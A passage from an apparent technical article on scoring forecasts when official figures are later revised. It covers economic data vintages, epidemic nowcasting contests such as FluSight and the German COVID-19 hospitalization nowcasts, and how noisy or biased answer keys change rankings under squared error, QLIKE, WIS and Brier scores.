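Comparisons of a model with an extended version of itself are more vulnerable to revisions. Suppose an evaluator adds an input to a model and tests whether the forecasts improve. If the input is useless and the revisions contain noise, an evaluator using the usual tests on a large enough sample will typically conclude that the bigger model is better about half the time, instead of 5% of the time. Clark and McCracken derive a replacement test that uses a standard error based on the coefficient errors.

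If the inputs are never revised, as with interest rates, training and scoring the models on the same release throughout, for example the first, can avoid the problem. The mathematics covers only linear regressions and revisions that stop after a fixed time, and does not cover benchmark revisions. Two chatbots that stay unchanged during a test are closer to the case Diebold and Mariano had in mind. The correction becomes relevant when someone fits a model to official data and refits it as new figures arrive.

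### A protocol with two targets

Ahmed's VINTAGE-TS, proposed in September 2026, applies several of these ideas to AI forecasting models. For each month, a system predicts both the first release and the mature value after 180 days. VINTAGE-TS scores the two predictions separately and treats neither value as the final truth.

The system also states how the two predictions are related, which shows how large a revision it expects. If *F* is the first release and *M* the mature value, then

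variance of the revision = variance of *M* + variance of *F* − 2 · covariance of *M* and *F*

Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the first published figure and about the revised one each has a standard deviation of one point. The revision, which is the difference between them, then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points if the two are uncorrelated, but 0.45 points if their correlation is 0.9. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about next month's figure and still be fairly confident that the agency will not revise it much.

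The protocol uses the same calendar for training. A system forecasting in June cannot learn from a mature value that takes effect in July, even if the evaluator already has it on file. If the agency has made no revision by day 180, the earlier value stands. If the archive does not cover that day or the value is missing, the label stays missing. Filling the gap with the latest value would put a figure of a different age into the answer key without anyone noticing.

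The central comparison is between two versions of Chronos-2, an existing AI model trained on many kinds of time series. One would receive only the current vintage, and the other would also receive the figures' revision history. Because the second version is the first with extra inputs, Clark and McCracken's warning about extended models applies. Ahmed estimates the uncertainty by resampling the differences between the two versions' errors in six-month blocks, a method that does not include Clark and McCracken's correction.

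So far, Ahmed has run the protocol only on synthetic data, with simple statistical models in place of Chronos-2. In the first run, on two monthly series, the average error on the mature value was 0.717 with the revision history and 0.748 without it, a difference well within the range of chance. Over five runs of an extended version, the error was higher with the revision history (1.231) than without it (1.007). The simple model's error on the mature value also rose with a longer delay, from 0.973 at 90 days to 1.046 at 365 days, possibly because training examples took longer to arrive.

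Ahmed also gave one model later revisions that should have been withheld. Its average error on the mature value fell from 0.748 to 0.671, although that could be chance. Its error on the first release rose from 0.979 to 1.173, a difference too large to put down to chance. The revisions had removed early reporting errors that carry over from one month's first release to the next, and a model needs information about those errors to predict a first release. Because a leak can make results on first releases worse, a poor result there does not prove that a test was free of leaks.

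## How are disease forecasts scored while the counts are still coming in?

Early counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths are nearly always too low, because some reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists know from experience how quickly reports come in, so they can estimate the complete count long before they have it. To score that estimate, they have to decide on which day to treat the count as complete.

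### The reporting triangle

A reporting triangle is a table with a row for each week in which events happened and a column for each delay before the reports arrived. This invented example shows hospital admissions as known at the end of week 4:

| Week of admission | Reported in the first week | Second week | Third week | Total so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 14 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
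| 2 | 89 | 16 | 5 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 80 | 15 | – | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | – | – | 80 | 100 |

The missing reports leave a triangular gap in the bottom right corner. Anyone who looked only at the totals so far would think admissions had dropped from 110 to 80 in two weeks.

A simple way to fill the gap is the chain ladder method, which insurers use for claims that arrive late. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, turn it into free software for health agencies. In simplified form, it works like this:

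1. Use past weeks to find the usual delays. In weeks 1 and 2, 160 of the 200 reports arrived in the first week, 30 in the second and 10 in the third, which is 80%, 15% and 5%.
2. Divide each incomplete total by the share that has usually arrived by then. For week 4 this gives 80 / 0.80 = 100, and for week 3 it gives 95 / 0.95 = 100.
3. Repeat the calculation for earlier dates, using only the reports that had arrived by then, and compare the results with what came in later. The size of these past errors determines the margin of error for the new estimate.

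The nowcast is 100 admissions for each week, so admissions have been level, not falling. An 80% share is realistic. In data from England on norovirus, a stomach bug, about 20% of the samples taken in a given week were still unreported when the week ended.

The method assumes that reports keep arriving at the usual speed. If only 70% of the week 4 reports had arrived, the true total would be about 114. Delays also differ between groups. Johnson and colleagues nowcasted German COVID-19 admissions of children under five using delays estimated from patients of all ages. The error was more than twice as large as with the children's own delays, probably because reports about young children arrive sooner.

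### Why percentages can fall

Late reports raise a count, which falls only when records are corrected. In January 2022, for example, the German state of Bremen removed a number of COVID-19 admissions from its records, presumably because the original entries were wrong.

Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, explain that percentages can move sharply in either direction because the two counts behind them can grow at different speeds. Suppose clinics first report 1,000 visits, 60 of them (6.0%) for flu-like illness, and late reports then add 400 visits. If 10 of the added visits are for flu-like illness, the share falls to 70 / 1,400 = 5.0%, even though the number of flu-like visits has risen. If 38 are, the share rises to 98 / 1,400 = 7.0%.

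This is how the share for region 2 could fall from 6.2% to 5.0% as more reports came in. It also means that dividing a percentage by 80% would not correct it. The usual direction of the revisions also changes during the winter. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) found that first figures for flu-like illness tend to be too low early in the US flu season and too high towards its end.

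### Two dates for every value

To learn how figures usually change, researchers need a record of what was reported on each past day. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has kept one for COVID-19 since April 2020. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a database of more than 170 series, from insurance claims to internet searches. Each value has a "time value", the day the tests or visits took place, and an "issue date", the day Delphi published it. These correspond to the reference period and the publication date.

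Delphi keeps every version of each value, and also archives official sources that lack a convenient record of their revisions. As with FRED, users get the latest version unless they ask for the data "as of" an earlier day.

Reinhart and colleagues recommend training forecasting models on the first versions of the data too. A model in daily use has to work from recent, incomplete figures, and it cannot learn how to treat them from a history of only corrected ones. But old versions are not always available. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* could not test the effect of revisions because nobody had kept the unrevised state figures for the seasons it covers.

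### Flu forecasts and peaks that move

Since the winter of 2013–14, CDC has run an annual flu forecasting contest called FluSight. Every week, teams forecast the share of visits for flu-like illness in each of the next four weeks, the week the season starts, the week it peaks and the height of the peak. In the 2015–16 contest, CDC took the correct answers from its report for week 28, in July, so there were about nine months to revise a figure for early October and about two to revise one for mid-May.

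The contest uses a logarithmic score, here without the minus sign of the version described earlier, so that 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse:

score = ln(probability given to the correct range)

For percentages, the correct range extends 0.5 percentage points either side of the official value. For the start and the peak, it extends one week either side. The CDC counts any score below −10 as −10. According to Brooks and colleagues, the organisers chose the wide range partly so that one unexpected revision could not give a team a score of minus infinity.

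With the wide range, CDC's rule is not strictly proper, as Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 4 or week 6, and certain not to come in week 5. An honest forecast puts 0.5 on each of the two weeks and scores ln(0.5) = −0.69 whichever is right. Putting everything on week 5 scores a perfect 0 in both cases, because week 5 is next to both weeks. Brooks and colleagues therefore did most of their own tests with the plain logarithmic score, which counts only the exact bin.

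Revisions matter most for forecasts of the peak. In February, the last week of January may have the highest count so far, and a forecaster who treats the data as final will give that week a probability close to 1. If late reports then raise another week's count above it, the forecast scores −10. Suppose this happens in one season out of ten. A forecaster who always gives the apparent peak a probability of 1 averages −1.0 under the plain score, while one who gives it 0.9, and gives 0.1 to the week that might overtake it, averages −0.33.

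Brooks and colleagues designed their model to account for later revisions to recent counts. For a two-week-old figure, for example, they look up how much two-week-old figures changed in past seasons, giving more weight to figures of similar size and from the same time of year. They draw possible revisions at random from these records to create thousands of versions of the season so far, then make a forecast from each and combine the results.

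One study tested a model on six seasons, from 2010–11 to 2015–16, with three kinds of input: final figures, figures as they stood at the time, and the same figures with simulated revisions. Final figures gave similar or better scores for every target and every week of the season, so a test that used them would have overstated the model's skill. Simulating the revisions closed part of the gap. Nearly all of that gain came from forecasts of the season's start and peak that were made after each seemed to have happened. For forecasts of the next four weeks' figures, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

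The same problem appeared in the 2017–18 contest, for which Reich and colleagues combined 21 models into one forecast. This forecast usually became very accurate about the peak week once the peak had passed. In more than half of the regions, it gave the correct range an average probability above 0.75 in every later week. In region 7, however, accuracy dropped sharply just after the peak because CDC revised the figures for the surrounding weeks.

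### Scoring a range

During the COVID-19 pandemic, most forecasters submitted ranges instead of a probability for every possible outcome. A typical forecast had a median and several intervals, such as one with a 50% chance of containing the true count and one with a 95% chance. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that the logarithmic score cannot be computed from these forecasts because it needs the full distribution. The paper recommends the weighted interval score, which became the standard.

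The first step is to score each interval. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the true value *y* with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) · (distance by which *y* falls outside the interval)

A narrow interval scores well if it contains the true value. If it doesn't, the penalty is larger for intervals that claimed more certainty: each unit of distance costs 4 points for a 50% interval and 40 points for a 95% interval. With *N* intervals and a median *m*, the weighted interval score is

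WIS = [ |*y* − *m*| + Σ α · (interval score) ] / (2*N* + 1)

Lower scores are better. Suppose the nowcast for week 4 has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 94 to 106 and a 95% interval from 80 to 120. Its score depends on the final count:

| Final count | Distance from the median | Score of the 50% interval | Score of the 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 10 | 28 | 40 | 5.2 |
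| 125 | 25 | 88 | 240 | 16.2 |

If an evaluator scores the nowcast when the count has reached 100 and again after ten more reports have come in, the nowcast's score more than triples. For a forecast that gives a single number, the WIS is the distance from the true value. A forecast that repeated the first count of 80 would therefore score 20 if the final count were 100 and 30 if it were 110.

The WIS is in the same units as the data, so large states and large waves dominate an average. Researchers therefore often divide it by the score of a simple baseline. For the nowcast above, this relative WIS is 1.6 / 20 = 0.08 if the final count is 100, and 5.2 / 30 = 0.17 if it is 110.

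The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020, collected forecasts in this format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths with counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University. A combination of all eligible forecasts was more accurate than any contributing model.

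Case forecasts did worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that only seven of the teams' models had a lower WIS than the baseline at state level. The baseline used the latest weekly count as its median for each of the next four weeks. When cases were growing quickly, fewer than half of the actual counts fell inside the combined forecast's 95% intervals. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

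Johns Hopkins avoided most backfill by listing cases under the day an agency reported them, not the day of the test. A late report then adds to the current week's count and doesn't change the counts for earlier weeks. This makes scoring easier, but forecasters then have to predict the reporting as well as the disease. If a state publishes nothing over a holiday, the count drops to zero and then jumps, although infections may have been steady.

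### Which day's data are final?

Backfill became a serious problem in Germany. In November 2021, the federal and state governments tied COVID-19 restrictions to the number of people admitted to hospital per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9. The official figure assigns each patient to the day a health authority registered their positive test, so someone who enters hospital three weeks after the test raises the figure for three weeks earlier.

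*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first figure for a day included only 50–60% of the admissions eventually counted towards it. About 85% had been reported after 14 days, and more than 3% were still missing after 70 days. The law applied the thresholds to the first figure without correction. A first figure of 3 usually rose to 5 or 6, but to less than 4 in Bremen, where reports arrived faster.

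Eight teams published nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, each covering that day and the previous 28. Before scoring began, the organisers announced that they would treat the data of 8 August 2022, about 100 days after the last nowcast, as final. The organisers' baseline repeated the current official figure. At national level, most models had a weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, of about a fifth of the baseline's. A model from the Technical University of Ilmenau came first, with about a tenth. For the most recent days, the average of all the nowcasts did best.

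Sudden changes in reporting caused some of the largest errors. In mid-November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most models underestimated the number of patients as a result. Nearly all the teams also gave intervals that were too narrow. The two teams whose intervals came closest to the right width, including Ilmenau, based them on the errors of their own past nowcasts.

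Ilmenau's lead depended partly on the choice of 8 August. Most of the other teams assumed that no reports would arrive after about 40 days, so their nowcasts were too low. Ilmenau allowed for 84 days and, if anything, tended to estimate too high. Wolffram and colleagues repeated the scoring with later versions of the data, in which the counts were higher. The other models' scores got worse, while Ilmenau's improved at first and then levelled off, so its lead widened.

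Another rule scores nowcasts against a mature value, the number of admissions reported within 40 days of each date. Under this rule, the combined nowcasts were clearly the best, and a version of the Ilmenau model adjusted to a similar limit did about as well as the other individual models. The original scores therefore partly reflected how well each team guessed how long reports would keep arriving.

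Wolffram and colleagues concluded that the 40-day rule might have been the better choice. With a single cut-off date, late reports could arrive for 259 days after the first day of the study but for only 100 days after the last. A fixed delay allows the same time for every day and defines exactly what the teams should predict. Very late reports may also matter less to hospitals, since many probably concern people who entered hospital long after their positive test, often for another reason. But a 40-day count leaves out some genuine patients, so it would understate the total.

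The rule has since become more common in tests of nowcasts. Johnson and colleagues scored their own nowcasts of the German data 40 days after each nowcast date, and their norovirus nowcasts after 50 days. Some studies still use a single cut-off date. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* re-examines the German nowcasts with the data of 8 February 2024 as the true values, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, even though the nowcasts are the same.

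### Forecasting the revisions themselves

Delphi's newest system, Delphi-RF, predicts how much a published figure will still change, and works for counts and percentages. For each series, Tang and colleagues chose a fixed delay after which most revisions are over, and treated the value at that point as the correct answer. A longer delay brings the answer closer to the final figure, but the system then has to learn from older examples. They capped the delay at 60 days for the daily series.

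The system estimates a range for the later value from the current figure, the day of the week, the time of the month and the size of the latest revisions to the figures from one day and one week before. Tang and colleagues tested it on daily US data from 2021 and 2022 and compared it with a baseline that repeats the average of the latest seven daily figures. They calculated the WIS on a logarithmic scale and converted it into an approximate percentage error. The table shows the errors for the earliest available figures, with the system trained on 180 days of data:

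| Series | Delay of the correct answer | Error of the baseline | Error of Delphi-RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed COVID-19 cases, Massachusetts | 14 days | 1,189% | 13% |
| COVID-19 share of outpatient insurance claims | 60 days | 57% | 17% |
| Positive share of COVID-19 antigen tests | 45 days | 14% | 7% |

The error can reach 1,189% because the logarithmic scale treats a count that is 13 times too small like one that is 13 times too large. On an ordinary scale, a count that is too low cannot be off by more than 100%, and the first figures for Massachusetts were missing about 92% of the cases. Almost any correction would beat a baseline this poor, including simply dividing by the usual share.

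Two established programs for nowcasting counts, NobBS and Epinowcast, are harder for Delphi-RF to beat. On daily COVID-19 counts, Delphi-RF was more accurate than NobBS and about as accurate as Epinowcast. Tang and colleagues also tested it on two sets of weekly counts. It was competitive on dengue in Puerto Rico. On flu-like illness nationwide, it was the most accurate for the first figures, but Epinowcast was better from about the fourth week, when all the errors were below 2.5%. Delphi-RF's clearest advantage over Epinowcast is speed. On insurance claims, it took about 24 seconds to train for each state and date, while Epinowcast took about 40 minutes.

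Delphi-RF was least reliable when the epidemic changed quickly. Its error a week after the event was usually below 15%, but rose during the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, when the pattern of revisions changed abruptly. With a 60-day delay, the newest complete example the system can learn from is two months old, and most of that wave passed within three months. People need good nowcasts most at such times, so the average error over the whole period makes the system look more dependable than it is.

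The 60-day values that the test treats as correct are also not quite final. In most states, insurance figures for 1 August 2021 kept changing for more than 180 days, so a nowcast that matched the 60-day value exactly could still differ from the final one.

### When researchers use final data on purpose

A live contest such as the German one is the strictest test, because nobody can use later data or adjust a model after seeing the outcome. It also includes missed deadlines and technical failures. But it produces results slowly, and a single unusual winter can decide the ranking.

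Replaying old vintages of the data gives more results. Brooks and colleagues tested six seasons this way, training the model for each season on all the others, including later ones. The results show how well the method handles incomplete figures, but because of this hindsight, they don't show exactly how it would have done in 2010.

Some researchers deliberately ignore revisions. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (Reich, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether case counts help to forecast hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. The researchers trained and scored all their models on the data as of 26 July 2022, to measure how well the models could forecast if final figures were available immediately. A forecast made on Monday even used Monday's counts, although a real forecaster would have lacked the last one to three days of data.

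This design can show whether one series contains information about another, without the effects of late reporting, but not how accurate a forecast would have been when it was made. In *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that final data give only a "best case". If a series runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes a week to arrive, health officials get one week's warning. Mellor and colleagues recommend repeating such analyses with the data as they stood at the time, wherever these exist.

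Tests that use final data can still show that an input doesn't help forecasts. Reich and colleagues found that case counts improved the forecasts only slightly and inconsistently. Counts by date of test, which are closer to the time of infection, did worse than counts by date of report at longer range and around the Omicron peak. Backfill affects test-date counts the most, so using final data should have favoured them. If they didn't help even then, they are unlikely to help a forecaster who has only the incomplete counts. If they had helped a great deal, the researchers would have needed the counts available when each forecast was made to find out whether the benefit was real.

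## When does an error in the reference answer change the ranking?

Even a carefully chosen mature value can be wrong. The insurance figures, for example, kept changing after 60 days. An evaluator can still use an imperfect answer key to tell which of two systems is more accurate, depending on what kind of errors the key contains and how the answers are scored.

### Errors that cost every system the same

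Write *x* for the true value, *r* for the reference value in the answer key and *a* for a system's answer. The reference error is *e* = *r* − *x*. The squared error that the evaluator measures is

(*a* − *r*)² = (*a* − *x*)² + *e*² − 2*e*(*a* − *x*)

The first term on the right is the squared error against the truth, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second term does not depend on the system's answer, so it is the same for every system. Only the third term can change the ranking. If the reference error averages zero and is unrelated to the truth and to the systems' answers, the third term averages zero, and every system's expected score rises by the average of *e*².

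Suppose the reference is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. Two systems with true average squared errors of 25 and 36 will then score about 125 and 136. The better system still leads by 11, but the worse system's error now looks only 9% larger when it is really 44% larger, so ratios of such scores are unreliable.

The noise also makes the lead harder to detect. If both systems' errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 127 questions with a perfect key, but only after about 934 with the noisy key. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) likewise warns that a score can preserve the expected order of two forecasts and still make it much harder to identify the better one in a small sample. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2021) shows that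 a more precise stand-in for the truth gives such comparisons more statistical power. Evaluators therefore have a reason to wait for mature values even when first releases are right on average.

Adding questions may not correct the ranking if the errors in the reference answers don't average to zero. Early counts of hospital admissions, for example, are nearly always too low. Suppose the first count for a week is 80 and the final count is 100. A system that answers 95 has a squared error of 25 against the final count, and one that answers 82 has a squared error of 324. Against the first count, their squared errors are 225 and 4. The same thing will happen in most other weeks, so the worse system will keep scoring better. A constant bias in the reference leaves the ranking unchanged only if the systems' answers are off by the same average amount in the same direction.

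### When a system shares the key's error

The result also fails if a system's answers are related to the reference error. The clearest case is a system that repeats a preliminary figure that also serves as the answer key. If the figure is off by 10, the system's squared error is 0 against the key but 100 against the truth. An independent system with an error variance of 25 scores 125 against the key, so it ranks below the copying system even though it is more accurate.

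Many systems will do something in between, mixing the published figure with other evidence. The table shows the expected squared errors if a system takes a weighted average of the preliminary figure and the independent estimate:

| Weight on the preliminary figure | Squared error against the truth | Squared error against the preliminary figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 125 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | 31 | 31 |
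| 100% | 100 | 0 |

The preliminary figure contains useful information, and giving it a weight of 20% produces the most accurate answers. But the measured score keeps improving as the weight rises to 100%, so a developer who tuned a system against this key would end up with one that copies the preliminary figure.

An error in the reference answer can favor chatbots that search the web, because they may find the same early report that the evaluator used to write the answer key. Scoring all models against a later value reduces the problem if the agency has corrected the error by then.

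### Scores that keep the ranking

Squared error has a property here that many other scores lack. Financial economists worked this out because they forecast volatility, or how strongly a price fluctuates. They usually measure volatility as the variance of the day's return, which nobody can observe even after the day ends. A common substitute is the squared return, which is right on average but very noisy.

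Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, gave a condition under which a noisy but unbiased reference preserves the expected ranking. If a system's loss (the penalty for its error) is plotted against the true value, the curvature must not depend on the system's answer. Squared error meets this condition because its curvature is always 2, so noise in the reference adds the same penalty to every system on average.

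Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calls a loss "robust" if it keeps the ranking in this way, and shows that under some technical conditions every robust loss has the form

*L*(*r*, *a*) = *G*(*a*) + *B*(*r*) + *C*(*a*) · (*r* − *a*)

where *C* is a decreasing function and *G* is its antiderivative. The term *B*(*r*) is the same for every system. In the only other place where the reference appears, it is multiplied by something that depends on the answer alone, so an unbiased error averages out. Squared error fits with *C*(*a*) = −2*a*, *G*(*a*) = −*a*² and *B*(*r*) = *r*².

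Squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference between answer and reference. For positive quantities, there is also one that depends on their ratio, up to terms that are the same for every system. Economists call it QLIKE:

QLIKE = ln(*a*) + *r*/*a*

A measure that counts a 10% miss the same for large and small values may suit quantities that vary greatly in size. Patton notes that forecasters of "true" economic growth, as opposed to the announced rate, face the same problem as forecasters of volatility. Patton's proofs cover positive quantities, and he expected them to be straightforward to extend to negative ones.

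Absolute error is not robust. The answer that minimises it is the median of the possible reference values, while the condition on the key concerns their mean. Suppose the truth is 100, and the key has a four-in-five chance of giving 90 and a one-in-five chance of giving 140. The key is right on average, but the two scores disagree about which answer is better:

| Answer | Distance from the truth | Expected absolute error against the key | Expected squared error against the key |
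|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 16 | 400 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 500 |

Ranking systems by absolute error can give the wrong order even when the reference is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If one system always misses by 9 and another is exactly right 70% of the time and misses by 20 otherwise, their average absolute errors are 9 and 6. If the reference is off by 10, with either direction equally likely, the averages become 10 and 13, and the ranking reverses. The weighted interval score used for disease forecasts has the same weakness, since it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

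The distortions can be large. Patton examined nine losses that economists had used with squared daily returns. For normally distributed returns, the forecast with the best expected score ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, depending on the loss. Under one of the nine, which compares square roots to reduce the influence of extreme days, the best-scoring forecast is 64% of the true variance. A better reference can remove most of this distortion. When Patton replaced the squared daily return with a sum of squared half-hourly returns, the figure rose to 96%, and with five-minute returns to 99%.

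Two robust losses can still disagree. Patton compared two forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 days. One averaged the previous 60 days equally, and the other gave more weight to recent days. Squared error slightly favoured the first, although the difference could have been due to chance. QLIKE favoured the second, and the difference was statistically significant with three of the four references. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that such rankings can even contradict each other completely. Robustness means that noise in the reference does not change the expected ranking under a given loss, so the evaluator still has to decide which kinds of error matter most.

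### Forecasting the truth or the measurement

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty because thermometers, wind gauges and human observers make errors. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only about the value used for scoring. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that when observations contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. Scores also depend on the quality of the instruments, so a better instrument can make unchanged forecasts look better.

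Suppose the true temperature follows a normal distribution with a variance of 2, and the thermometer adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The readings then have a variance of 3. For a normal forecast with mean *m* and variance *s*², the logarithmic score in the version where lower is better is

ln(*s*) + (*r* − *m*)²/(2*s*²) + ½ ln(2π)

Suppose one forecaster gives the correct mean and the correct variance of 2, while a rival gives the same mean but a variance of 3. Against the truth, the first forecaster has the better expected score, 1.77 to the rival's 1.80. Against the thermometer, the first forecaster's expected score is 2.02 and the rival's is 1.97, so the rival ranks higher. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) describes how a perfect forecast can look too narrow for this reason. An evaluator who finds that a system's ranges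 contain too few of the official figures should therefore check whether the ranges or the figures are at fault.

Ferro corrects the score so that its average equals the score against the truth. In the formula above, this means subtracting the variance of the observation error from (*r* − *m*)². The perfect forecast's expected score then returns to 1.77 and the rival's to 1.80. The evaluator needs to know how large the observation errors usually are, but not the error in any particular reading.

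Bessac and Naveau's alternative also uses what is known about the usual range of true values. They average the score over all the true values that could have produced a reading, weighting each by how likely it is. As with noisy first releases, this pulls unusual readings towards the long-run average.

One test of this correction used a month of hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin. Under the test's assumptions about typical wind speeds and measurement errors, the correction moves each reading about 14% of the way to the average. A weather model's logarithmic score was 1.97 against the uncorrected readings and 1.81 after the correction, close to the ideal 1.76. The standard deviation of the hourly scores fell from 1.52 to 1.15. However, the result depends on the assumed distribution of true wind speeds. If the evaluator took this distribution from one of the competing models, the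 correction could favour that model.

Someone who scores forecasts against first releases could estimate the error variance from past revisions and subtract it from the score. This correction is right only if the revisions remove noise. If they add new information instead, first releases vary less than the final values, and the subtraction makes the score less accurate.

### Yes-or-no questions

Errors in yes-or-no answers cannot average out in the same way, because if the truth is "yes", the answer key can be wrong only by giving "no". *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* mentions tornado sightings and pilots' reports of ice on aircraft, where ignoring such errors misrepresents a forecast's skill. Forecasting questions can have the same problem when someone settles them before all the evidence is in.

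A common score for these questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better. If the key gives "yes" with probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has the expected score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The best forecast is *q*, the probability that the key will list "yes". If the key contains errors, *q* differs from the event's true probability. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3, but 40% of real "yes" cases first appear in the key as "no", while real "no" cases are always recorded correctly. Then *q* = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

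| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the early key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.162 |
| 0.18 | 0.224 | 0.148 |

A forecaster who knows the true chance does better by reporting 0.18. The evaluator can't detect this problem from the scores, because both look better against the early key than against the truth.

Equal error rates in both directions still pull the best report towards 0.5, while one-sided errors pull it towards 0 or 1. If 20% of the "yes" cases and 20% of the "no" cases are recorded wrongly, the best report for the same event is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 instead of 0.3.

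Plain "yes" and "no" answers are less sensitive. If the key is wrong on a random 10% of questions, whatever the truth or the systems' answers, then true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same. One-sided errors can reverse it. Suppose there are 100 questions with 30 true "yes" answers, and the key again gives "no" for 12 of these:

| System | Correct on the 30 "yes" cases | Correct on the 70 "no" cases | True accuracy | Accuracy under the key |
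|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 90% | 78% |
| B | 15 | 70 | 85% | 85% on average |

System A loses 12 points for correctly answering "yes" in cases that the key wrongly marks "no". System B answered "no" in half of the cases where the correct answer is "yes", so the key's errors raise its score about as often as they lower it. A benchmark about disease outbreaks could penalise the system that recognises more outbreaks in this way if official confirmation often comes late.

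### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the key is wrong in each direction can correct for the errors. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues developed the correction in *Learning with Noisy Labels* to train models on mislabeled examples, and Liu and Chen (2018) applied it to probability forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*.

Let *u* be the share of true "yes" cases that the key gives as "no", and *v* the share of true "no" cases that it gives as "yes". Write *S*(yes) and *S*(no) for the ordinary scores that a forecast would get for each outcome. The corrected score is

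- if the key gives "yes": [(1 − *v*) · *S*(yes) − *u* · *S*(no)] / (1 − *u* − *v*)
- if the key gives "no": [(1 − *u*) · *S*(no) − *v* · *S*(yes)] / (1 − *u* − *v*)

In the example, *u* is 0.4 and *v* is 0. A forecast of 0.3 has ordinary Brier scores of 0.49 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no". Its corrected score is (0.49 − 0.4 × 0.09)/0.6 = 0.757 if the key gives "yes", and still 0.09 if it gives "no". When the truth is "yes", the forecast gets 0.757 in 60% of cases and 0.09 in 40%, which averages 0.49, the same as its ordinary score for "yes". Over all cases, the honest forecast of 0.3 again has an expected score of 0.210, which is better than the 0.224 for a forecast of 0.18.

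The correction makes the result less certain. It multiplies the difference between a forecast's two possible scores by 1/(1 − *u* − *v*), which here raises it from 0.40 to 0.67. The variance of each score is *q*(1 − *q*) times the square of this difference. It rises from 0.034 with a perfect key to 0.066, so the evaluator needs about twice as many questions for an equally precise estimate of the forecaster's score. If 40% of the labels were wrong in each direction, the evaluator would need about 30 times as many. If *u* and *v* add up to 1, the key carries no information about the truth and no correction can help.

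The error rates also have to be right. In the example, an evaluator who assumes that 40% of "yes" cases are missing when only 20% are would overcorrect, making 0.40 the best report. Comparing early and mature answers on older questions can give an estimate of the rates, but it will mislead if recording has since become faster, or if errors are more common on the questions that one system answers especially well.

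Liu and Chen offer a method for calculating error rates when the truth never becomes available. They collect several reports about each event and calculate the error rates from how often one report is "yes", how often two both are, and how often three all are. They also have to know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer, because otherwise mostly correct reports would look the same as mostly reversed ones. The method assumes that the reports' errors are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. News outlets that copy the same agency story would break this assumption, and their agreement would make the story look more reliable than it is.

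### How many labels would have to change?

An evaluator often knows roughly how many labels might be wrong, but not which models the errors favor. In an accuracy table, changing one label can at worst take a point from the leader and give one to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If at most *m* labels can change, a leader ahead by more than 2*m* questions will stay ahead.

If system A gets 412 of 500 questions right and system B gets 391, A leads by 21. Changing one label can shrink that lead by at most two, by taking a point from A and giving one to B. A therefore stays ahead if ten labels change, but eleven changes could put B in front. An evaluator who has the stored responses can narrow this down, because changing a label affects the lead only if the two systems answered that question differently.

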